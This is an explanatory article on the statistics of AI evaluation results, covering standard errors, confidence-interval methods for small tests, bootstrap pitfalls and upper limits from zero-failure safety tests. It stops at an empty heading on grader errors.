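# The statistics behind evaluations of AI output: pass rates, sampling and agreement between graders

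## What does a pass rate measure?

In an evaluation, an AI system attempts a set of tasks, and a person or a program scores the results. Developers run evaluations to compare models, buyers read them to choose between products, and safety teams use them to find out how often a model misbehaves. Most evaluations report a proportion, such as 80% of questions answered correctly or 3% of harmful requests complied with. The statistics of proportions are much older than AI, but AI researchers have only recently begun to apply them carefully to their own results.

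To test how well a language model (a system that generates text, such as the ones behind chatbots) solves school mathematics problems, a team might collect 500 of them. Each problem is an *item*, and the team gives each item to the model once. One attempt at one item is a *run*, which yields one output. A *grader* then marks each output as a pass or a fail. For mathematics, the grader may be an answer key. For other tasks, it may be a program that executes code, a person, or a second language model, called a *judge*. The *pass rate* is the number of passes divided by the number of outputs, so 400 passes give a pass rate of 80%.

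The figure would have been different with another 500 problems, another set of answers from the same model or a stricter grader. So 80% is an estimate, and interpreting it requires knowing how far off it may be and exactly what it estimates.

### One mark as a coin toss

The simplest model treats each mark as the toss of a biased coin. The mark Y equals 1 (pass) with probability θ and 0 (fail) with probability 1 − θ, so its mean is θ. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of Y² is θ as well. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which gives θ − θ² = θ(1 − θ). The variances of independent tosses add up, so the total over n tosses has variance nθ(1 − θ). Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n²:

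Variance of the pass rate = θ(1 − θ) / n

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the standard deviation the pass rate would have if the team repeated the evaluation many times. Since θ is unknown, the team uses the observed pass rate instead. For a pass rate of 80% on 500 items, 0.8 × 0.2 / 500 = 0.00032, so the standard error is √0.00032 = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points.

The standard error is largest for a pass rate of 50% (2.2 points on 500 items) and shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. It falls with the square root of n, so the team needs four times as many items, 2,000, to halve its standard error of 1.8 points. Many well-known tests are far smaller than that. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has 164 items, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts the standard error at about 4 points for a model that solves half of them.

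### The meaning of a confidence interval

The usual 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of 80%, from 76.5% to 83.5%. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal curve, which the average of independent tosses follows closely only when there are many of them. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other interval methods.

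The 95% describes the method, not any particular range. If a thousand teams each ran such an evaluation independently and computed an interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain θ. Statisticians call this share the *coverage*. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1934, insisted that coverage applies to the long sequence of intervals and not to any single one. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* likewise distinguishes a confidence procedure, which is random, from the interval that a team reports, which is "observed and fixed".

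In Neyman's framework θ is a fixed number that either lies between 76.5% and 83.5% or does not, so the common reading that it has a 95% chance of lying there is wrong. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals understand such statistics. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval. About 2% of the participants got all six right, and experience made no meaningful difference. Researchers who ran a Spanish replication disputed the marking scheme and defended a version of the probability reading as correct, which Lytsy and colleagues reject.

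For the 500-item test, the misreading makes little numerical difference. A Bayesian calculation does put probabilities on θ, starting from an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. If it treats all values as equally plausible, it gives a range within a fraction of a point of the same one. About 83% of repeat results would land inside the first interval. Many researchers believe 95% would, a related mistake that matters more in practice. Both the first result and the repeat have sampling error, so the difference between two independent results has a standard error √2 times as large as that of either one. A team that repeats its test on 500 new problems should expect to land outside 76.5–83.5% about one time in six, even if nothing has changed.

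The interval also depends on the statistical model behind it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the stated coverage holds only when every assumption holds, including assumptions about how researchers collected the data and chose which analyses to present. For an AI evaluation, that means asking what random process produces the passes and failures.

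### Three sources of error

Treating each result as a coin toss combines three possible sources of error in a pass rate: which items are in the test, which outputs the system happened to produce, and which mistakes the grader made.

Wang, a researcher at Meta, uses an example test of 100 true-or-false questions to show the effect of question choice alone. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and both always give the same answers, so rerunning the test changes nothing. B is still not reliably better, because the scores depend on which questions were drawn. If each question drawn has a 50% chance of being one that A answers correctly, A's score has a standard deviation of 5 questions across sets of 100, and a gap of 2 is well within that.

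Outputs are random because a language model normally picks each next fragment of text partly by chance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so on the remaining fifth the result depended on the run. Evaluators also choose what counts as a repetition. In the evaluations that *Measured or Real?* (2026) examines, rerunning the same prompt gives identical answers, and the repetitions instead vary the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options.

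The team records the grader's verdicts, so θ is the probability that the grader marks an output as passing, which need not be the probability that the output is right. If the grader is biased, adding items does not remove the bias; correcting it requires separate data on the grader's error rates. A program used as a grader can also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used the hidden test suite of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and acknowledge that it is not exhaustive. A faulty solution can therefore pass, and their variance model has no term for that error.

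### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Statisticians call the quantity that a study is meant to estimate its *estimand*. A pass rate could be an estimate of at least two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls them *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is the system's expected pass rate on the fixed items of one test, and generalized accuracy is its expected pass rate over all potential items similar to the test's.

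To see why the difference matters, give each item i its own probability pᵢ that the system passes it on a given run. If the 500 items are fixed, only the outputs can vary from one repetition to the next, and with one run per item the variance of the pass rate is

average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n

If a repetition would also bring new items, the spread of the pᵢ from item to item counts too:

[variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / n

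The sum in the square brackets equals θ(1 − θ), where θ is now the average of pᵢ over the population of items. The coin-toss formula is therefore correct for generalized accuracy if the items are independent draws. For benchmark accuracy, it generally gives too large a value.

Three imaginary systems, each with an expected pass rate of 80% on 500 items, show by how much:

| How the system does on the 500 items | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
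|---|---|---|
| Passes every item with probability 0.8 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Always passes 350, never passes 50, passes 100 with probability 0.5 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |
| Always passes 400, never passes 100 | 0 | 1.8 points |

Suppose the system in the middle row scores exactly 80%. Its 95% interval is 78.0% to 82.0% for benchmark accuracy and 76.5% to 83.5% for generalized accuracy. Both intervals are valid, but for different estimands. In the bottom row, the system always passes half the items and never passes the other half. Its score on the fixed set has no sampling noise, but the coin-toss formula still gives a nonzero error bar. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) uses this kind of extreme case to make the point.

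One run per item cannot distinguish the three rows, since each can produce 400 passes and 100 fails. The wider interval is available from a single run; the narrower one needs at least two runs on each item, to show how often the verdict flips. NIST's researchers met the same gap in real results. They tested 22 models on sets that included GPQA-Diamond, a collection of difficult science questions, and NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, describes the simple-average intervals as valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. (The publication's own proposal, a family of regression models that can tighten the generalized interval, belongs with the analysis of repeated runs.)

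Leaving the estimand unstated can also produce an interval that is wrong both for new problems and for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five runs on each of 99 problems, treating the 495 marks as independent. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems (a median factor of 2.05 across 14 systems) and about twice as wide for the fixed set (1.96).

The right estimand depends on the claim. Ye assigns benchmark accuracy to reports about a fixed, published test and to audits of a fixed collection. Wang's example is a driving-theory exam with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know those questions. But people usually want to know whether a model can do school mathematics, not just whether it can solve 500 particular problems, and that is a claim about items outside the test. The choice of estimand can change the conclusion. NIST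 notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in which case the results can support the claim that B did better than A on this test without supporting the claim that B is better at this kind of question.

### The population that no one sampled

Generalized accuracy requires a population of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, assumes that the questions in a test "were drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions". This assumption lets us treat a score on particular questions as evidence of the skill they test.

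The obvious objection to treating test items as a sample from a larger population is that no one drew them at random. There is no list of all school mathematics problems from which the team picked 500 at random. Test authors write items, collect them from websites and exams, or use whatever is available. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems on LeetCode, so their set is a complete count of one time window, not a random sample. They call treating it as a sample from a population "an idealisation" and also report results for the fixed set.

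One response is to claim only benchmark accuracy, which needs no population of items. This claim is safer, but it doesn't cover problems outside the test, so it leaves out most of what readers want from the number. The other response is to treat the population as a thought experiment and ask how much the score would have moved if the same process had produced a different, equally good set of items. The question is sensible even when nobody can carry out the draw, and ignoring it amounts to assuming that the score would not have moved.

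The second response seems better for most purposes, but generalized accuracy covers less than its name suggests. NIST defines the wider population as items similar to those in the test, so the test determines the population. An interval for generalized accuracy on competition-style algebra extends only to other competition-style algebra questions. Whether the model can help a pupil with a badly worded homework question depends on how much homework differs from the test, and a standard error computed from the test does not measure that difference.

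### Evaluations as experiments

Miller writes, "Fundamentally, evaluations are experiments." The current discussion of error bars for language models largely starts from that article. Wang adopts its approach to estimating variance, and Ye cites it for the population view. The formulas were already in textbooks. Miller objected that the field reported scores in the spirit of "highest number is best", with the top result in bold type and often no check on whether the lead exceeded the noise. An experiment's score, unlike a contest's, is a measurement of something else, so the experimenter should report its precision and should work out beforehand whether the test is large enough to detect the difference in question. Other sciences have long had methods for both, which evaluators can borrow.

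Researchers have been slow to adopt uncertainty estimates and statistical tests. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16% used either to compare results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, still describes the adoption of such methods as uneven.

Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, but trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school problems. Anyone counting wins would pick Dreadnought. However, only the MATH difference has a 95% interval that excludes zero (Galleon ahead by 1.2 to 3.8 points), and Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend towards favouring Galleon. This slightly overstates the evidence. The HumanEval interval runs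 from Dreadnought ahead by 7.2 points to Galleon ahead by 1.0, so the data are compatible with Dreadnought being much better at programming. A buyer who needs a coding model would have to run a larger test to be confident which is better.

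## How precise is a pass rate from a small test?

Tests of specialist skills tend to be small because good items are expensive. Law students and attorneys annotated the 510 contracts in CUAD, a test of legal reading, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists smaller tests, such as MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning contests, and AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems. The individual parts of a larger test can also be small. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had about 300 problems in 23 categories at the time of the paper, and some categories had fewer than three.

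Suppose a model passes 17 of 20 items, a pass rate of 85%. The true rate θ may be higher or lower, and there are several ways to compute an interval for it. On a test this small, the methods give noticeably different intervals. All of them treat the 20 marks as independent tosses of the same coin, so they are intervals for generalized accuracy.

### The textbook interval

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors to each side rests on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), which states that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal curve. Write x for the number of passes and r = x/n for the observed pass rate. Then in about 95% of repetitions,

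|r − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Putting r in place of the unknown θ on the right-hand side gives the *Wald interval*:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For 17 passes in 20, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/20) = 0.080 and the interval runs from 69.4% to 100.6%. No pass rate can exceed 100%, and this model's must be lower than 100% because it failed three items. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the interval extends above 100% when the share of failures is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²), and below 0% when the share of passes is in that range. In any test of 14 or more items, one, two or three failures put the upper limit above 100%. With no failures, r(1 − r) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, although 20 correct answers don't prove that the model is perfect.

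Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for real results from two small tests. One has 20 items and asks models to spell out words by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. The other is the 15 problems of a 2025 AIME paper. Some of the Wald intervals ran past the end of the scale, and others had zero width.

Cutting the interval off at 100% doesn't fix its coverage, because the problem comes from using r in place of θ in the standard error. If the true rate is 85%, the model will pass 19 or 20 of the 20 items about 17.6% of the time, and the Wald interval will miss the true rate in both cases. After 19 passes it starts at 85.4%, and after 20 it contains only 100%. Rare, very low scores also produce intervals that miss, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 82% of the time.

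Some analysts replace 1.96 with a larger factor from Student's t-distribution, the standard adjustment for small samples of normally distributed measurements. On this test, the resulting interval is 67.9% to 102.1%, which extends even further above 100%, and the interval after a perfect score still has zero width. The t-distribution assumes that the estimated variance is independent of the mean, but for pass/fail results the mean determines the variance.

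### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

E. B. Wilson published a better method in 1927. He kept θ under the square root in the standard error formula and, in effect, tested every candidate value of θ against the data. A candidate stays in the interval if the observed pass rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from that candidate. For an observed rate of 85%, the lowest such candidate is about 64%, where the standard error is 10.7 points, and the highest is about 94.8%, where it is 5.0 points. The interval therefore extends about 21 points below the observed rate and 10 points above it.

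To find the two ends exactly, square the inequality and solve the resulting quadratic equation, (r − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/n, where z = 1.96. The solutions are

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(n r(1 − r) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 17 passes in 20, the interval is (18.92 ± 3.67)/23.84, or 64.0% to 94.8%. Its centre, 79.4%, is roughly the pass rate after adding two imaginary passes and two fails. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull turned this into a shortcut that is easy to do by hand, which adds two of each and then applies the Wald formula, here to 19 passes in 24.

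The *Clopper–Pearson interval* (1934) does without the normal curve and uses exact coin-toss probabilities. Its lower end is the value of θ at which 17 *or more* passes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%:

Sum over k from 17 to 20 of C(20, k) θᵏ(1 − θ)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. The upper end is the value at which 17 *or fewer* passes would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving by computer gives 62.1% and 96.8%. This interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is. It usually covers more than it needs to, because passes come in whole numbers and the method can seldom leave out exactly 5% of the possible results.

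The Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, the distribution of plausible values of θ before the test. Multiplying a uniform prior, under which all values are equally plausible, by the probability of the data, which is proportional to θ¹⁷(1 − θ)³, gives the *posterior*, the distribution of θ after the test. Here it is a standard curve called the Beta distribution:

θ given the data ~ Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) = Beta(18, 4)

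Cutting 2.5% from each tail leaves a 95% interval of 63.7% to 94.6%. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%. With that prior, the interval is 65.1% to 95.6%, according to the tables in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001).

| Method | 95% interval for 17 passes in 20 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 69.4% to 100.6% |
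| Wilson | 64.0% to 94.8% |
| Agresti–Coull (add two passes and two fails) | 62.9% to 95.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 62.1% to 96.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 63.7% to 94.6% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 65.1% to 95.6% |

The Wald interval differs from the others because it sits too high on the scale, not because it is narrow. It is about 31 points wide, the same as Wilson's. More generally, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* that three of the four alternatives they studied are on average shorter than the Wald interval unless θ is near 0 or 1.

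Choosing a good method puts the interval in the right place, but only more items make it much narrower. These are the widths of the 95% Wilson interval, in percentage points:

| Observed pass rate | 20 items | 100 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.1 | 19.2 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 85% | 30.8 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 22.7 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

A score of 85% on 20 items is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from one in 20 to more than one in three. Two passes on three items give a Wilson interval of 21% to 94%, which is valid but too wide to be of much use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a software package that prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

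### How often the intervals contain the truth

To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known pass rates. They drew 100 true pass rates at random, with all values from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each true rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which made 80,000 simulated tests. They then computed each method's intervals and counted how many contained the true rate. Across five repeats of the simulation, the standard errors of the coverage figures were about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

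Wald intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have at every test size. With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage even on the smallest tests, and Clopper–Pearson intervals tended to be too wide.

However, the design favours the Beta interval, because the true rates came from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior that the interval assumes. A Bayesian interval has exactly the right coverage on average when its prior matches the real distribution of θ. Wilson's interval had no such advantage, so its good result is more informative.

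An average over all true rates also hides how erratically the Wald interval's coverage varies. Brown and colleagues calculated the exact coverage for particular values of θ and n. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Adding items does not reliably improve coverage. If the true rate is 20%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 items but 92.8% with 98.

In their most striking case, the true rate is 0.5%, which could be how often a model produces a bad output. Coverage rises slowly as the test grows, reaching 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop happens because counts are whole numbers. With exactly one bad output in 591, the upper end of the interval just reaches 0.5%, but with one in 592 it falls just short. About 15% of tests of this size have exactly one bad output, and at 592 items all of their intervals miss the true rate.

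Textbooks often say that the Wald interval is safe when a test is expected to produce at least 5 (or 10) passes and as many fails. Brown and colleagues checked this for very large tests and found that coverage can still fall to 87.0% with at least 5 of each expected, and to 90.5% with at least 10. Under the same conditions, the coverage of Wilson's interval can fall to 93.6% and 93.8%. Its coverage can drop to about 84% when the true pass rate is very close to 0% or 100%. Near 100%, for example, a single failure pushes the lower end of the interval for the failure rate above the very small true value. Brown and colleagues offer a correction.

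For tests of up to 40 items, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. For larger tests they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, because it is simple and differs little from the others at that size. They call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". Some of the statisticians who commented on their article disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta preferred too much coverage to too little, and pointed to newer exact intervals that guarantee the stated coverage but are narrower than Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues replied that these intervals can still be 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals, and that most statistical models are too approximate to justify a strict guarantee.

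That reply seems right for an ordinary benchmark score. But when a developer has to show that a model leaks private data in less than 1% of cases, people will rely on the upper end of the interval as a limit, so it is reasonable to accept the wider interval that an exact method gives.

### Why the bootstrap does not help

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. The analyst draws 20 marks at random from the 20 observed, putting each back before drawing the next, and records the pass rate. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the recorded rates as the interval. The procedure doesn't assume a normal curve, so it seems well suited to small tests.

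For a pass rate, the bootstrap has the same flaw as the Wald interval. When 17 of the 20 marks are passes, each draw is a pass with probability 0.85, so the bootstrap simulates coin tosses with θ set to the observed rate. It shows how much scores would vary if 85% were exactly right, not which other values of θ could have produced 17 passes. The interval is 70% to 100%. If the model passed everything, every redrawn set would also contain only passes, and the interval would have no width.

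Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws per interval, and coverage was still well below the stated level. More redraws would not help, because they all come from the same 20 marks. Arawjo, who builds evaluation software, ran separate simulations for tests of under 100 items and warns researchers against using bootstrap intervals on tests that small. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which presents a large-scale evaluation tool, also notes that the simple bootstrap can be biased in small samples. The tool offers Wilson intervals for accuracy.

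Miller also advises against the bootstrap in simple cases, but his reason is that the central limit theorem already gives a good standard error, so the bootstrap is unnecessary.

### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller's first recommendation to evaluators is to compute standard errors with the central limit theorem (CLT) and to take 1.96 of them on each side for a 95% interval. Bowyer and colleagues wrote *Don't Use the CLT* largely to oppose that practice, but the two positions are closer than the title suggests. Miller's condition is "a large number of questions", and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works for thousands of independent items, so the disagreement is about mid-sized tests.

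Miller applies the formula to HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items. One of his fictional models scores 83.6%, or about 137 passes, which gives a Wald interval of 77.9% to 89.2% and a Wilson interval of 77.1% to 88.4%. The ends differ by less than a point, and few decisions would depend on that. The choice of interval matters more for a model that passes 162 of the 164 items. Its Wald interval is 97.1% to 100.5%, and its Wilson interval is 95.7% to 99.7%. The upper limit on how often the model writes faulty code is therefore 2.9% with the Wald interval and 4.3% with the Wilson interval.

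Whether the textbook formula is safe depends more on the count of the rarer outcome than on the number of items, even in tests with thousands of items. Brown and colleagues found coverage of only 89.8% at 1,876 items when the true rate was 0.5%. Thousands of items are therefore enough for pass rates in the middle of the scale but can be too few for rare misbehaviour, which many safety tests try to measure.

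Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no test size above which the formula becomes acceptable, because whether a test is large enough depends on the case and is hard to know beforehand. They suggest using the better methods at every size, since these work no worse on large tests and SciPy, a free Python library, computes the Wilson interval in one line. Their argument is persuasive for a single pass rate. Unlike Wilson's formula, though, Miller's also works for scores that are not simply pass or fail, such as partial credit.

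Miller also suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score, as other sciences do. Arawjo prefers intervals, arguing that a standard error alone assumes a normal curve and encourages overconfidence. If a report also gives the number of items, as Miller recommends, readers can use it with the pass rate to calculate a Wilson interval themselves.

### Does the choice of prior matter?

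Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single pass rate. Their case for Bayesian intervals is stronger when items come in related groups or two models are compared, because there are fewer good ready-made formulas for those cases. A common objection to Bayesian intervals is that they depend on the prior, so two analysts with the same 17 passes can report different intervals.

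A strong prior can outweigh the data from a small test. Suppose an analyst uses the prior Beta(100, 20), meaning they are already fairly sure that the model passes about 83% of such items. After 17 passes in 20, the interval for the pass rate is about 77% to 89%, compared with 64% to 95% under the uniform prior. The prior has as much weight as 120 earlier items, so it outweighs the 20 in the test. That is reasonable if the analyst has already tested the model on 120 comparable items, but if the prior came from a hunch, the interval is narrow mostly because of that hunch.

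Bowyer and colleagues accept the point about strong priors and avoid them. They use the uniform prior so that the test results alone determine the interval, and they note that an informative prior gives the best intervals only if it is right, which an evaluator can seldom know. They also tested the uniform prior in cases where it described the true pass rates poorly. In some runs the true rates clustered around 83%, 50% or 17%, and in others they were fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. With clustered rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of items grew. Coverage generally stayed at least as good as the Wald interval's. These runs also remove much of the concern that the main simulation favoured the Beta method.

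The choice between weak priors makes little difference. Moving from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior shifts each end of the 17-in-20 interval by about one percentage point. Wilson's formula uses no prior, but it also pulls the interval towards 50%, an effect that critics associate with priors. It centres the interval as if there were about two extra passes and two extra fails, while the uniform prior acts like one of each. Malay Ghosh, another of the commentators on the 2001 article, suspected that almost any symmetric Beta prior would do for this purpose. An evaluator who distrusts Bayesian methods can use Wilson's interval and will report nearly the same numbers on this test.

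## What does a test with no failures show?

Safety tests often end with no failures. Suppose a team sends a model 300 requests for other people's private data, and the grader passes all 300 replies. The observed failure rate is 0%, and the textbook interval around it has zero width. But a model that leaks data once in 500 requests would also get through 300 requests without a failure more than half the time. The team can calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a result with no failures would be surprising.

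### The rule of three

Let f be the true failure rate, so that a run passes with probability 1 − f. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls as f rises. The upper limit is the value of f at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, the limit is 0.99%. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, so

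f ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this *rule of three* widely known in a 1983 article for doctors, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients had the event, they wrote, we can be 95% confident that its chance "is at most 3 in n". The rule always gives a slightly higher limit than the exact calculation. For 20 patients, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives 15% by the rule and 14% by the exact calculation.

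The rule is one-sided. It puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper end because the lower end is zero anyway. Some statisticians keep the two-sided convention, which allows only 2.5% at each end and replaces the 3 with about 3.7. Bland does this in *Detecting a single event* and gets an upper limit of 1.2% for 0 in 300. To get the limit down to 1%, a team needs 299 runs without a failure using the one-sided version and 368 using the two-sided one. Either is valid, but a report should state which one it uses.

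| Clean runs | One-sided 95% limit | Two-sided 95% limit | Failures in a million uses at the one-sided limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.8% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.62% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.22% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.100% | 0.123% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.012% | 100 |

A test of 300 runs with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs with no failures.

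A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing all 30,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. If the team planned to allow one failure, it would need about 47,400 runs to support the same limit.

### A limit is not an estimate

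One of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, 12 times the old agent's known risk. But with the old agent, 167 patients in a row would also have no reaction about 78% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that either agent is safer.

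Using the limit as if it were an estimate can cause harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with a case from one author's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-alarm rate at no more than 0.023%. With that figure, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, a positive result means a 1.8% chance of disease. The paper's best estimate of the false-alarm rate was 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3% chance, about three times the figure from the apparently cautious limit.

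Winkler and colleagues also show that the choice of prior matters far more here than it did for 17 passes in 20. After 300 clean runs, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 1.0%, almost the same as the rule of three, but the Jeffreys prior gives 0.64%. For the contrast agent, they prefer a prior based on the old agent's record, which lowers the limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. This is reasonable if the new agent resembles the old one. But teams often test a new AI model to find out whether it behaves like the previous one, and a prior that assumes it does defeats the purpose of the test.

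### Independent runs under the conditions of use

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. If the model leaks data only under a certain server setting, and the team runs all 300 requests with one setting, the effective sample size is 1, and the upper limit is 95%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In the example, a hidden condition stays on or off for a whole series of attempts, and every attempt succeeds if it is on and fails if it is off. If the condition is on 1% of the time, each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance of two successes in a row would be 1 in 10,000, but here it is also 1%.

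Their main subject is how much a clean record shows about a long series of later attempts. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent at each one in turn. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten runs at each. At 97.5% confidence, the 40 failed runs are still compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per milestone, which gives a chance of about 6 in 100,000 of four successes in a row. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, the record supports a 1% limit on the overall chance of success for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts.

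Both figures also hold only if the runs represent the conditions of use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that an agent does no better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared starting point, and note that the test does not check this. In the private-data test, the 300 requests were short and in English, so the result does not bound the failure rate in long conversations or other languages.

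A clean test also means less if the team kept testing until it got one. After a failure, developers usually patch the model and test again. Suppose the patches do nothing and the failure rate stays at 1%. Each new test of 300 runs has a 4.9% chance of being clean, so over ten rounds the chance of at least one clean test is about 40%. A team that reports only the clean round therefore can't claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

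In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, which can mean one that the existing fixes would not handle. Testers can update the limit after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough, because with the stated confidence it stays above the true risk throughout. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than a standard estimator's limit, even when that limit made no allowance for repeated checking. The guarantee depends on independent tasks drawn either from the conditions of use or from a different mix of tasks for which the method corrects.

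*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses a related problem that arises when tracking many kinds of failure. If a team tracks 20 kinds and reports a separate 95% limit for each one that did not occur, every limit has its own chance of being wrong. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the chance that any of them is wrong at 5% or less, but raises each limit after 300 runs from 1% to about 2%.

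### Random sampling and deliberate search

Many safety teams use *red-teaming*, a deliberate search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of sampling at random. In an afternoon, red-teaming can find a failure that random sampling would miss in 30,000 runs, and one reproducible example proves that the failure is possible.

But a search for failures doesn't measure how often they occur. If 5 of 300 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 1.7% of ordinary requests will cause a failure, because the attackers chose inputs they thought likely to succeed. If all 300 attacks fail, the rule of three doesn't apply either, unless future attackers will draw their attacks from the same distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it explores the wrong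 kind of input or stops too early.

Random sampling can show that a leak occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, but this is little reassurance if someone can publish a prompt that causes the leak every time. A random sample is better evidence about accidents in ordinary use, while a search by skilled people is more informative about determined attackers, even though nobody can put a confidence level on a search that finds nothing.

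### When the grader misses failures

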